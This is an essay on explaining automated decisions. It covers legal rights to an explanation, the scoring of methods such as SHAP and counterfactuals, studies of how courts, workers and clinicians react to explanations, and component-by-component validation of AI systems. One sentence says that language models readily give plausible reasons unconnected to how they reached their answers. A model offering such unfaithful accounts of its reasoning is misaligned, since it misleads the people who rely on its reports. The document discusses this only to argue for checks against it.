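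*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the law, concludes that the EU's right to an explanation "now has content". Two newer EU laws contain similar rights, and the UK and the US have their own rules.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, and about the significance and consequences of the processing |
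| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, human intervention, a chance to respond, and a review |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
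| UK data protection law since February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention, and a way to contest it |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, whether by a person or a model | The specific main reasons |

The credit directive covers more cases than the GDPR because automated processing only has to be "involved". It applies even when a loan officer treats a model's score as one consideration among several, a case the GDPR right may not cover. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the directive's provisions have applied since 20 November 2026, so courts have had almost no time to interpret them. The explanation must cover the "logic" of the processing and its effects on the decision. Górski points out that "logic" could mean anything from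 a notice that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the directive already provides the right there. Article 86 should matter more to a job applicant whom an employer rejected after a model ranked the applications.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. This does not necessarily postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is a remedy for individuals and not one of the Act's design and documentation duties. In practice, however, the right depends on those duties. As Sovrano and colleagues describe, the Act requires developers to document how a system works and to tell the organisations that use it how to interpret its output. Those organisations then explain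 decisions to the people affected. An employer that has to explain a rejection before its supplier has prepared this documentation may have little information to give the applicant.

The UK's new rules allow more fully automated decisions than the GDPR does, but require the safeguards in the table. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account. In the US, a lender has to give a refused applicant the main reasons, such as "excessive obligations in relation to income", and cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. It does not have to say how much each reason counted or what would have led to an approval, so the refused applicant would not learn that low debt would have been enough.

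### Do explanation methods meet these duties?

Researchers have proposed many ways to match explanation methods to legal rights. In 2026, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber published a systematic review of this work, whose title refers to a "translation gap" between law and explainable AI. According to SmarterArticles, they found that the literature meant to connect the two mostly fails to do so.

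Different laws require explanations for different purposes. In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and others compared the GDPR with the rules on product safety and liability, and with the plausibility checks expected of people who manage a company on behalf of others. They concluded that each legal basis requires explanations with different properties. An engineer investigating an accident needs a level of technical detail that would make a letter to a refused customer useless.

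Legal experts don't seem to regard any of the standard methods as a safe choice. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports a study in which they judged several technical explanations against the GDPR. They found shortcomings in how understandable the explanations were, what information they contained and how well they would help people exercise their rights. The study could not establish that any one method complies. The experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would let people use their rights. The Court of Justice reasoned the same way about a month later.

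#### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, and a legal expert among them worked out which properties each article of the AI Act requires. By their reading of Article 86, an explanation should include only features that influenced the decision, omit none that matter, change little when the input changes slightly, and be short. It should also resist manipulation, which they gave half weight. A method's overall score is the average of its scores for faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, each with a maximum of 1.

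SHAP came first for Article 86:

(1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8

It received full marks for faithfulness and lost points mainly because its explanations can involve many features. Anchors, which produces short rules, came second with 0.68. LIME gets 0.40 by the same formula. DiCE, which searches for several different counterfactuals, gets 0.67. Its lowest marks are for stability, because it can give different answers each time it runs.

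The ranking held when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2. They did not run the same test on their own ratings of the methods, which probably matter more. They also say the scores are not proof of compliance.

SHAP's full marks for faithfulness are less convincing when the explanation is for a refused borrower. The Court suggested telling people how different data would have affected the decision, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP cannot guarantee correct conclusions about that. A counterfactual that the bank has confirmed by running its model shows this directly, so it is probably the safer choice for explaining a credit decision in the EU, despite its lower score. The bank could deal with the instability of counterfactuals by fixing its search procedure in advance.

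Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that most research on explainable AI pursues technical measures of quality instead of compliance with the AI Act, and that technical explanations alone cannot meet all the Act's duties. Some duties concern what one organisation must tell another, so a better algorithm would not fulfil them.

#### An accurate explanation of a wrong decision

SmarterArticles also describes a 2026 paper in which three researchers in Germany showed that the mathematics of the most popular explanation methods prevents people from using them to find out whether a decision about them was wrong. SHAP, for example, works entirely from the model's outputs. If a credit agency confused CK with someone who has the same name and a large unpaid debt, SHAP would attribute her low score to the debt. This explanation would be faithful to the model even though the decision was wrong.

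CK could still use that explanation, because she would know that the debt wasn't hers. People often know facts about their own lives that the model lacks, so an explanation can help them find an error even though it doesn't identify one. This works for mistakes in the data, but less well if the data are correct and the model has learned a bad rule, because a single applicant can't tell that the model is wrong about people like them.

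### Should companies justify decisions instead?

Górski argues that consumers should not be given a technical explanation, even an accurate one. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and the reasons that support it. A judge's written decision sets out facts, legal rules and an argument that connects them. No one expects it to report the judge's mood or brain activity, but Górski says that explanation methods often give that kind of account.

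LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM came from developers who wanted to improve their models. When researchers showed lawyers the output of these methods, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret text with some words highlighted. A company that sends such output to a customer may technically comply with the law while telling the customer nothing useful, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

A justification would give the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and the steps in applying those rules to the facts. For example, a bank might write that an applicant earns €2,000 a month and already repays €900, that the new loan would add €400, and that its policy limits repayments to half of income. The applicant could reply that one of the debts is already paid off, that the bank has miscalculated, or that the limit is unreasonable. They could also cite the credit directive, which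 requires banks to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. A SHAP value of −16.25 for debt would give them much less to argue with.

A justification may not give the model's actual reason, because the bank can write one whatever the model did. Suppose the model refused the applicant because of their postcode, and regularly approves people in other areas who repay as large a share of their income. Every statement in the bank's letter could still be true, even though the repayment limit was not the reason for the refusal. Courts have some protection against this because judges' decisions are often public and a higher court can review them, but a refused applicant does not see the bank's other decisions.

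Górski argues that the right to an explanation should include both a technical explanation and a legal justification. This is a stronger position than dropping technical explanations, and it fits the Court's insistence on what the company "actually applied". The applicant would mainly read the justification, while someone at the bank or the regulator would use the technical explanation to check that the justification gives the real reasons for the decision. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write the letters to applicants, with a layer of logical rules to catch false statements. That layer would have to check the reasons in the letter as well as the facts, because language models readily give sensible reasons that had nothing to do with their answers.

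*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic, calling rights to an explanation "reassuring but ultimately misleading" because legal reasoning and machine reasoning do not match. This seems too strong for credit decisions. A model may not handle debt as a lawyer would, but the bank can still check whether the model would have approved the same person with less debt.

### How people react to explanations of decisions against them

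Unlike the advisers and doctors in other experiments, participants who receive a decision have no advice to follow or reject, so researchers ask whether they find the decision fair, trust the process, accept the result or would appeal.

People's views of an automated decision depend heavily on whether it favours them. Pfeuffer, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, reports an online experiment in which 929 people read about AI systems that allocated resources. The researchers varied whether the outcome was favourable and whether transparency was low, balanced or high. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system. If a bank surveys successful and unsuccessful loan applicants together, their ratings may therefore depend more on who got a loan than on how well the bank explained its decisions.

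#### Explaining a court's AI

A study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin avoided this problem by asking all its participants, 859 UK adults, to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

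| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

These changes are substantial, but they did not make opponents supportive. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people who received an explanation were about neutral on whether the process was reliable, still slightly negative in their emotional trust, and still somewhat inclined to appeal.

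Explaining how a court's AI works in general reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points from explaining its recommendation. People who receive only the general explanation learn little about whether the AI made a mistake in their own case, so most of the effect apparently did not depend on knowing why the case went the way it did.

The researchers attribute the rise in trust to a feeling that the process was fair, and above all to a feeling of respect, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. These percentages are less certain than the differences between the groups, because the researchers could assign the explanations but not the feeling of respect. If respect explains most of the effect, a court could reduce appeals with any courteous explanation, even an inaccurate one. The participants were also imagining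 a case, whereas real litigants have money or freedom at stake and often have a lawyer who will check the explanation for flaws.

Two earlier experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people see proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge's decisions were easier to interpret or when the parties received a hearing. People seemed to prefer human judges largely because they thought human judges were more accurate and thorough. An explanation can change that belief without making the AI judge more accurate.

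#### Explaining ratings to delivery workers

*Demystifying AI for the Workforce* (Yang, Lu and Cooke, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,107 workers from a large food delivery platform in China, where algorithms assign orders and rate performance. The experiment compared counterfactual explanations with factual ones, which give the causes of a result. It also compared local explanations, which concern one decision, with global ones, which describe how the system works overall.

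Counterfactual explanations increased workers' acceptance of the algorithm's decisions, and workers found local explanations more meaningful than global ones. But explanations that were both counterfactual and local reduced acceptance, which the researchers attributed to mental overload. Workers who accepted the decisions also reported better relations with the platform, though they may have liked the platform to begin with.

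The result about the combination is awkward for the Court of Justice's suggestion, since telling CK how different data would have changed her score is both counterfactual and local. But the researchers' own example raises a doubt about the cause. In Journal of Management Studies' *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, they contrast two messages to a rider called Alex. The bad one attributes a lower rating to a 15% rise in "latency" relative to an average and to a deviation from the "optimal algorithm". The good one advises Alex to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. The good message is both counterfactual and local, while the bad one is a factual explanation full of jargon, so length and wording may matter more than the combination. A rider in traffic also has much less time to read than someone at home with a letter from a bank.

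Alex also can't use the good message to challenge the rating. Despite its jargon, the bad message contains a claim that Alex could dispute, perhaps because a restaurant had been slow to prepare the food. A plain factual sentence would be better than either: "Your rating fell because your deliveries in the centre took 15% longer than average." It might lead to more complaints, and the platform would then have to find out which were justified.

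### When an explanation discourages a challenge

EU law requires explanations so that people can challenge decisions, but the institution that writes the explanation usually benefits if they don't, because appeals cost money and a successful one is embarrassing. *When AI Becomes Your Boss* advises companies to treat explainable AI as a management tool rather than merely as technical disclosure. The Dublin researchers think the rise in trust strengthens the perceived legitimacy of courts that use AI. Neither aim is improper, but an explanation that serves them well may not be what a person with good grounds for a challenge needs.

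*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the provider and recipient have opposing interests. The provider can choose whichever baseline or distance measure suits it. The objection is weaker where the law prescribes these choices or an authority can rerun the model. It applies fully to a bank that chooses its own method and explains its decisions only to the applicants it has refused.

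An explanation that reduces appeals can leave either more or fewer wrong decisions uncorrected. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and corrects every wrong refusal that someone appeals. Without explanations, 30% of both the rightly and the wrongly refused appeal, so the bank receives 300 appeals and corrects 30 mistakes. One kind of explanation reassures everyone equally and cuts appeals to 200, of which 20 come from people who were wrongly refused. Another kind shows people whether they have a good case. It also cuts appeals to 200, but 80 of them come from people who were wrongly refused. The bank handles 100 fewer appeals either way, but 80 wrong refusals stand with the first kind and 20 with the second, compared with 70 without explanations.

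The Dublin experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it measured how many people wanted to appeal, not whether they had grounds to. A better experiment would deliberately include some wrong decisions, as researchers already do when they test advice to doctors and loan officers, and count appeals separately for right and wrong decisions. A bank or regulator could get similar evidence from real cases by having someone independent decide again a random sample of refusals that no one appealed.

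## Field studies, interviews and surveys of models in use

Field studies can show what staff do with a model's advice when they have other demands on their time and their mistakes cost their employer money. In a study at a fashion company, staff did better with a model whose reasoning they couldn't understand than with one whose reasoning they could.

### Allocating stock at a fashion company

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on how a company's allocators used two models' recommendations. Allocators are employees who decide how many units of each product to send to each of the company's shops. If they send too few, the shop runs out, and if they send too many, the stock may not sell. Sara Brown's article for MIT's business school, *Why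 employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

For half of the decisions, the allocators received recommendations from a readable model, a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine learning model that was much harder to follow. It used 16 weeks of data and accounted for promotions and holidays. The two models performed similarly, and both made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' initial judgements.

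When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the unreadable model than from the readable one, and performed better with it. Overruling the readable model led to more frequent shortages, fewer sales and lower revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees (ten decision makers, two managers and two of the models' developers) to learn why allocators overruled the readable model. They call one reason "overconfident troubleshooting". Allocators who disagreed with the model made up stories about why it had gone wrong, and overruled it because they overestimated how well they understood it.

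Suppose the readable model gives last week's sales a weight of 0.5, the week before 0.3 and the week before that 0.2, and a shop sold 12, 8 and 5 handbags. The forecast is 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.4. An allocator who had expected to send six can see that last week's 12 pushed the forecast up, decide that a coach party must have caused those sales, and send six after all. If the machine learning model recommends nine, the allocator can't see which sales figure to dismiss in this way.

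The other reason was that the allocators knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test the unreadable model. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing". People who are unsure what to do often follow others they expect to know more, and here those others shared the allocators' job and experience.

According to Brown, the researchers think the combination of the two reasons mattered. The experiment can't separate them, because the model that allocators couldn't question was also the one their colleagues had worked on. The models also used different information. The three-week average ignored holidays, so an allocator who overruled it because a holiday was approaching had a sensible objection. But the lower sales suggest that the allocators' objections were often mistaken. A cleaner test would give everyone the same model and show only half of them how it works.

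A study of one firm and one task can refute the claim that people always accept a model more readily when they can follow it, but it can't show how often the opposite happens. Stock allocation may be an especially hard case for readable models, because no one can check a forecast until the shop has sold the goods. The Siemens inspectors could check a highlighted spot immediately, and Senoner and colleagues found that heatmaps cut the inspectors' median error rate to a fifth. The stock allocation result also depends on the model being fairly good. If the three-week average had contained a mistake as serious as the pneumonia model's asthma rule, the allocators would have been right to overrule it.

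### Loan predictions at a bank

In *Explainable AI Helps Bridge the AI Skills Gap*, Carter and Hersh (2022) surveyed 685 analysts, managers and other workers at a large bank about a model that predicted whether a loan's final disbursement would be late. The researchers put the model's predictions on a dashboard and surveyed the workers before and after they used it. Some of the managers and analysts, chosen at random, also saw explanations, which included Shapley values for each loan's features and measures of how well the model performed.

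Explanations were associated with higher ratings of the predictions' usefulness but lower ratings of how well people understood them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations win trust by improving understanding. A chart of Shapley values may have made people realise how little they knew about the model, in which case the lower ratings of understanding may have been more accurate.

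An earlier abstract by Carter and Hersh, *Will AI Accelerate the Intra-Firm Digital Divide?*, reported that explanations raised trust by 4.5% overall and made senior employees and self-described AI novices five to seven times more likely to trust the predictions. These groups were much less trusting to begin with, so the absolute increase may still have been small. The later version reports only "some evidence" that reluctant groups respond more strongly.

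The same people received both Shapley values and performance figures, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A manager who learns that a model is usually right has a good reason to trust it without looking at the Shapley values. The ratings also don't show whether anyone made better decisions about late loans.

Staff trusted the predictions more when the loans were more complex. This fits the fashion company's results, where the unreadable model had its advantage when allocators felt very uncertain. People may rely on a model more when they are less confident in their own judgement, whether or not they understand the model.

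### A hospital warning system without explanations

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina put a black-box model into routine use without explaining its individual predictions. The system, Sepsis Watch, warns staff about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. About one in five patients admitted to the hospital develop it, and about one in ten of those die there.

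Developers built a deep learning model from the records of 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour it estimates whether each emergency patient will meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within four hours, and it sorts patients into colour-coded groups. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital watches the list on a tablet, reads the chart of anyone at high risk, and phones the emergency physician, who decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis.

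In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), the developers say they made interpretability a lower priority partly because doctors don't agree on a definition of sepsis and don't fully understand why it develops. They also note that doctors use laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work.

The developers tried to earn trust in other ways. Front-line physicians proposed the project in 2016, and the team included nurses and physicians from several specialties. The team evaluated the model at Duke instead of relying on results from elsewhere. Before the launch, they showed staff how the model compared with other methods and went through individual cases in which it could detect sepsis hours before doctors diagnosed it. Physicians kept the final decision. The project also led to three partnerships with research groups inside and outside Duke to evaluate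 the system (Sendak, 2020).

#### How the staff took it

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) draws on interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians, starting four months after Sepsis Watch launched. The nurses considered the system accurate and much better than an earlier warning score. The physicians trusted it less, saying it missed some patients with sepsis and raised false alarms about others. One complained that every call disrupted their work.

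Another physician had noticed that a call seemed to come an hour after every order for blood cultures, a test for infection. If so, the calls mostly reflected the physician's own suspicion. Without explanations, the physician could only guess from the model's behaviour how it worked, and had no way to check. The developers could have tested the guess by running the model on the same records with the order removed.

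The physicians did hear reasons from the nurses. One nurse described starting a call with the patient's complaint and the tests the physician had already ordered, to show that it was not a "cold call". A physician who agreed to treat a patient after such a call was responding to a colleague's reading of the chart as well as to the model. Sepsis Watch is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that clinicians will accept unexplained advice. The nurses were also uncomfortable judging patients on little information and often waited for more to appear in the record before calling, which used up some of the warning time the model was supposed to provide.

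The nurses had received extensive in-person training and data on the programme's success. The physicians had heard about it in meetings and by email, and believed they were already good at recognising sepsis. Any of these differences could explain why the nurses trusted the model more. Several physicians asked for feedback on its results, including cases it had caught and they had missed, so that they could trust it more. Sandhu reports that both groups lacked the knowledge to assess the model's validity, but these physicians were asking for evidence that it worked.

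Much of the published evidence comes from people with a stake in the system. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) disclose in *A Path for Translation of Machine Learning* that four of them are named inventors of the model. A company licensed the model from Duke, but they hold no shares in that company. Four of Sandhu's 15 interviewees had helped to design the programme. Duke had no comparison group that received explanations, so no one knows whether explanations would have persuaded the physicians to accept the model.

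Unlike MYCIN, Sepsis Watch became part of the hospital's routine, even though it did not explain its predictions. Physicians would have had to type in MYCIN's data themselves, whereas Sepsis Watch takes its data from the hospital's electronic records, and a nurse does the extra work.

### What clinicians say they want

When asked in general terms, physicians have long said that they want explanations. In a survey published in 1981 by Randy Teach and MYCIN's developer Edward Shortliffe, physicians ranked explanation among the features they most wanted in a computer program that gives medical advice. Few physicians could have used such a program at the time, so they were reporting what they expected to need.

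Many clinicians still have little experience with AI explanations, so researchers tend to show them a prototype and ask what they think of it. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals in which only 27.5% received explanations from the AI systems they routinely used.

#### When an explanation is worth reading

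For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. They wanted explanations mainly for complicated patients and difficult decisions. One nurse said a recommendation about which bed to put a patient in needs less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which doctors might confuse with another lung disease. Interviewees thought junior staff would need explanations more than senior staff, who might look at them only when the model's output differed from their own view.

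They also wanted explanations they could act on. Length of stay, for example, is a poor reason for an alert, because staff already know that patients who stay longer are at higher risk. A trend in blood pressure or breathing shows them what to examine. Seven of the 14 asked for explanations to be simple, short and optional.

Haas and colleagues showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three explanations of the same prediction of a patient's risk of sudden deterioration from heart failure. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to read. They found the short rules from Anchors too superficial. They liked that counterfactuals suggested what to do, though a treatment that lowers the predicted risk may have no effect on the patient's heart.

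#### When two explanations disagree

Rahman and colleagues also tested how clinicians react when two methods explain the same alert differently. They used a model that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient's condition may trigger a hospital alarm. For each of two real cases, interviewees saw two lists of the three main factors behind the prediction. In one case, one list put the vital sign that later set off the alarm first, and the other omitted it. In the other case, both lists included the sign but ranked it differently.

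The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient whichever list they saw, and some pointed out that different evidence often leads doctors to the same conclusion. Six said they would put accurate predictions ahead of accurate explanations. One nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

That attitude makes sense for an alert that only sends someone to the bedside, but it would be riskier if the explanation determined the treatment. The alerts in both cases were correct, so the interviews can't show whether clinicians would notice a false alarm when the explanations conflict. When interviewees preferred one of the lists, they tended to choose the one that matched their own thinking. One doctor said a method made more sense because it "fits with my ground truth". Comparing a list with their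 own judgment is a reasonable way for clinicians to check whether it describes the patient, but it doesn't test whether the list describes the model.

#### Trust that grows with use

Eleven of Rahman and colleagues' 14 interviewees said that their trust would depend on repeated use, consistent performance and seeing how patients fared. The researchers conclude that explanations matter most at the beginning and less as users gain experience with a tool. However, they interviewed each person only once, and none of the interviewees had used an AI-driven decision support tool. Three had used no computer-based decision support at all. The conclusion therefore rests largely on how interviewees expected their trust to develop.

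Other interviews had similar findings and limits. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, watched psychologists at a Danish online clinic use a model that suggests which of four conditions to treat. The psychologists first tried to make sense of the model, then considered what could go wrong, and finally decided when they would rely on it. Charts of the model's uncertainty and lists of the evidence for and against each suggestion helped with the first step. The psychologists would trust the model only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a warning about suicide risk. They also wanted continuing data on its performance. The patient records were synthetic, so the psychologists' decisions did not affect anyone's treatment.

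For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Wu, Vera and colleagues interviewed 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina. They likewise concluded that trust is conditional and develops over time. The staff had tried a mock-up with three patients whose risk levels the researchers had filled in for illustration, so they could judge whether the LIME chart was clear but not whether the model was right.

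Interviews like these are good for finding out what matters to people and why, but they are poor evidence of how many people share a view. Rahman and colleagues recruited through current and former collaborators, who then suggested others, so the interviewees may be unusually interested in the subject. Even a random sample of 14 would have a 23% chance of missing a view held by one clinician in ten. The published counts also show only how many people raised a point. If six interviewees said that accuracy matters more than explanation, the other eight didn't necessarily disagree.

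### Comparing what people ask for with what they do

Twelve of the Australian clinicians said that they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own reasoning. But a model improves results only when it is right, the clinician would have been wrong, and the clinician follows it. The Tapestry allocators often faced similar cases, and being able to follow the model's reasoning helped them reject good advice. Clinicians may therefore ask for explanations that match their thinking and get little benefit from them when the model could correct a mistake.

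Users ask for evidence of results, and there is more behavioural evidence that seeing results can affect what they do. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* studied managers at the clothing retailer Zara, who set clearance prices with help from a system that recommends them. According to IESE Business School, most managers were more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had too many to check. Zara then changed its dashboards to give managers clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned, and those who had overridden the system most began to follow it more. The new feedback showed managers the results of their own pricing without explaining how the system chose a price. This does not show whether following the system more often led to better prices.

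Colleagues may influence people more than interviews suggest. Only two of the 14 Australian clinicians said opinion leaders influenced their trust, and one of the two wanted clinicians with relevant expertise to endorse the algorithm. At Tapestry, colleagues' involvement was one of the two main explanations for why people accepted a model they couldn't follow. Intensive care may differ from retail, or people who imagine using a new tool may not think to mention whom they would ask about it.

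Relying on colleagues is sensible if they know something about how well the model works, and the Tapestry employees did because they had helped to test theirs. A respected doctor who has only seen a demonstration could be just as effective at persuading a ward to adopt a model, but would have much less reason to think it should be used.

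## How a system is validated component by component

Several of Duke's emergency physicians wanted to know how Sepsis Watch's warnings had turned out. They were asking for validation, which an explanation of each warning would not have provided. An organisation can validate a whole system by comparing its final outputs with known answers. It can also validate each component separately, which shows where errors arise and lets engineers repair one part without rebuilding the rest. A component can be a black box, as long as someone can specify what it must do.

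### The procedure

Suppose a bank wants a system that reads loan applications and recommends approval or refusal. Its engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the system into components whose outputs someone can check. Here, a reader turns scanned payslips and bank statements into text, a sorter picks out the applicant's monthly income and debt repayments, and a recommender applies the bank's lending policy to those figures.
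2. Write a specification for each component, stating which inputs it must handle, what counts as a right output and how often it must be right. The reader's might cover payslips scanned above a certain resolution, and require every amount to match what a careful clerk would type in for 99% of applications.
3. Test each component on the inputs it will really receive. The reader needs scans from real applications that played no part in its training. The sorter needs the text that the reader actually produces, misread digits included.
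4. Check the interfaces. The sorter might report annual income when the recommender expects monthly income, or enter zero for a missing bank statement, which the recommender would take to mean no debt. Both components could still pass their own tests.
5. Test the whole system on new cases, against a result that matters to the bank, such as whether borrowers repaid. If every component meets its specification and the loans still go badly, the specifications are wrong.
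6. Monitor the system in use. Staff can recheck a random sample of applications by hand, the software can send unfamiliar documents to a person, and the engineers can repeat the tests whenever something changes, such as the layout of a large employer's payslips.

Testing only the whole system can hide a faulty component. Flaherty's *Getting to trust AI* describes a trial in which an autonomous Royal Navy vessel stopped dead in empty water just before a helicopter crossed its path at 100 knots. The vessel had apparently taken the helicopter for a ship, because the helicopter was transmitting on the radio system that ships use to report their positions. Giving way to a ship moving that fast would probably have been correct, so a tester who watched only the vessel's movements might have passed it. Testing the component that identifies nearby traffic could have exposed the mistake.

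### From the components to the whole

Suppose each of the bank's three components is right on 99% of the inputs it receives in use, and the system counts as right only when all three are. If their errors are independent, the system is right 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 97.03% of the time.

Errors often aren't independent, since a blurred scan may confuse both the reader and the sorter. But three components that are each wrong on 1% of applications can spoil at most 3% between them, and they spoil that many only if no two ever fail on the same application. The system is therefore right at least 97% of the time, however the errors are related. In general,

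system error rate ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ

where each q is one component's error rate. Long chains need very good components: with 20 of them, each right 99% of the time, the guarantee falls to 80%.

Neither figure holds if the engineers tested a component on the wrong inputs. Suppose they tested the sorter on clean text that clerks had typed. It might be right 99% of the time on that text but only 90% of the time on the reader's output, where columns run together even when every digit is correct. The guarantee for the system would then be 100 − (1 + 10 + 1) = 88%, but the engineers would still believe it was 97%, because they had not tested the sorter on the reader's output.

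### How many tests it takes

If a component fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So after 300 tests without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n tests without a failure, this upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If one test fails, the engineers need 473 tests in total to reach the same conclusion.

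The tests have to be a random sample of the conditions of use. Three hundred video frames of one landing show much the same conditions, so they are closer to one test than to 300.

Testing cannot practically show that failures are very rare. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Aviation authorities generally want a catastrophic failure condition to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

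Testing components separately does not reduce the number of tests needed. If the bank's whole system passes 300 tests, the upper limit on its error rate is about 1%, with 95% confidence. If each of its three components passes 300 tests, the upper limit on the system's error rate is about 3%, and the confidence that all three component limits hold may be as low as 85%. Testing components has other advantages, such as finding some errors sooner. A clerk can check today whether a payslip was misread, while the bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

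### A retinal scan system in two parts

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A mapping network labels each point in the scan as one of 15 classes, which include healthy tissues, signs of disease and flaws in the image. A separate referral network reads the resulting map and recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. A doctor can compare the map with the scan to check, for example, whether the mapping network marked fluid in the right place.

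To train the mapping network, specialists labelled parts of 877 scans by hand, usually about three of the 128 slices in each. The trained network then drew maps for 14,884 further scans, and the researchers trained the referral network on those maps and the correct referral for each patient. The referral network therefore learned from the kind of maps it would receive in use, including their mistakes. The final system combined five separately trained copies of each network.

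The researchers tested the whole system on 997 other patients, using later medical records to establish the right referral. The system's referral was wrong for 5.5% of them. Eight experts also made referrals from the same scans alone. The best two were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% of patients, and the other six did significantly worse than the system. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of them came close to the system's accuracy.

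The system did not recommend observation alone for any of the 252 patients who needed urgent referral. By the calculation above, the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as 1.2%, which would matter in a hospital that sees thousands of urgent cases.

#### A new scanner

De Fauw and colleagues then tried scans from a different manufacturer's machine, on which the same tissues look different.

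| Scanner | Change to the system | Wrong referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 55 of 997 (5.5%) |
| New | None | 54 of 116 (46.6%) |
| New | Mapping network retrained | 4 of 116 (3.4%) |

The mapping network had marked extra layers of retina in the unfamiliar images. Anyone who looked at the maps could see they were poor. The five copies of the network also produced very different maps, and a hospital could use such disagreement as an automatic warning that a scan is outside the system's specification.

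To repair the system, the researchers added 152 partly labelled scans from the new machine to the mapping network's training data. They did not change the referral network and needed no new scans with known referral decisions. This worked because the referral network's input is the mapping network's map of tissues, which should look the same whichever machine took the scan.

The 3.4% error rate comes from only 116 patients, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, and the system may not be better on the new scanner than on the old one. It did less well in a small trial with a third type of scanner, where retraining on six labelled scans reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%. All the test scans came from Moorfields. *Disease classification of macular Optical Coherence Tomography scans using deep learning software* (2019) reports that the training data came from the same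 sources, so a hospital with different patients would need to run its own tests.

The division also limits what the system can use, because the map gives each point a single label. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out information needed for other diagnoses. A doctor can check the map, but the referral network that uses it is still a black box.

### Why a single network resists division

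De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network end to end, from raw scans to referral decisions with no map in between. It had the same 5.5% error rate, so dividing the system had not measurably reduced accuracy. However, a hospital could not have validated the single network in parts.

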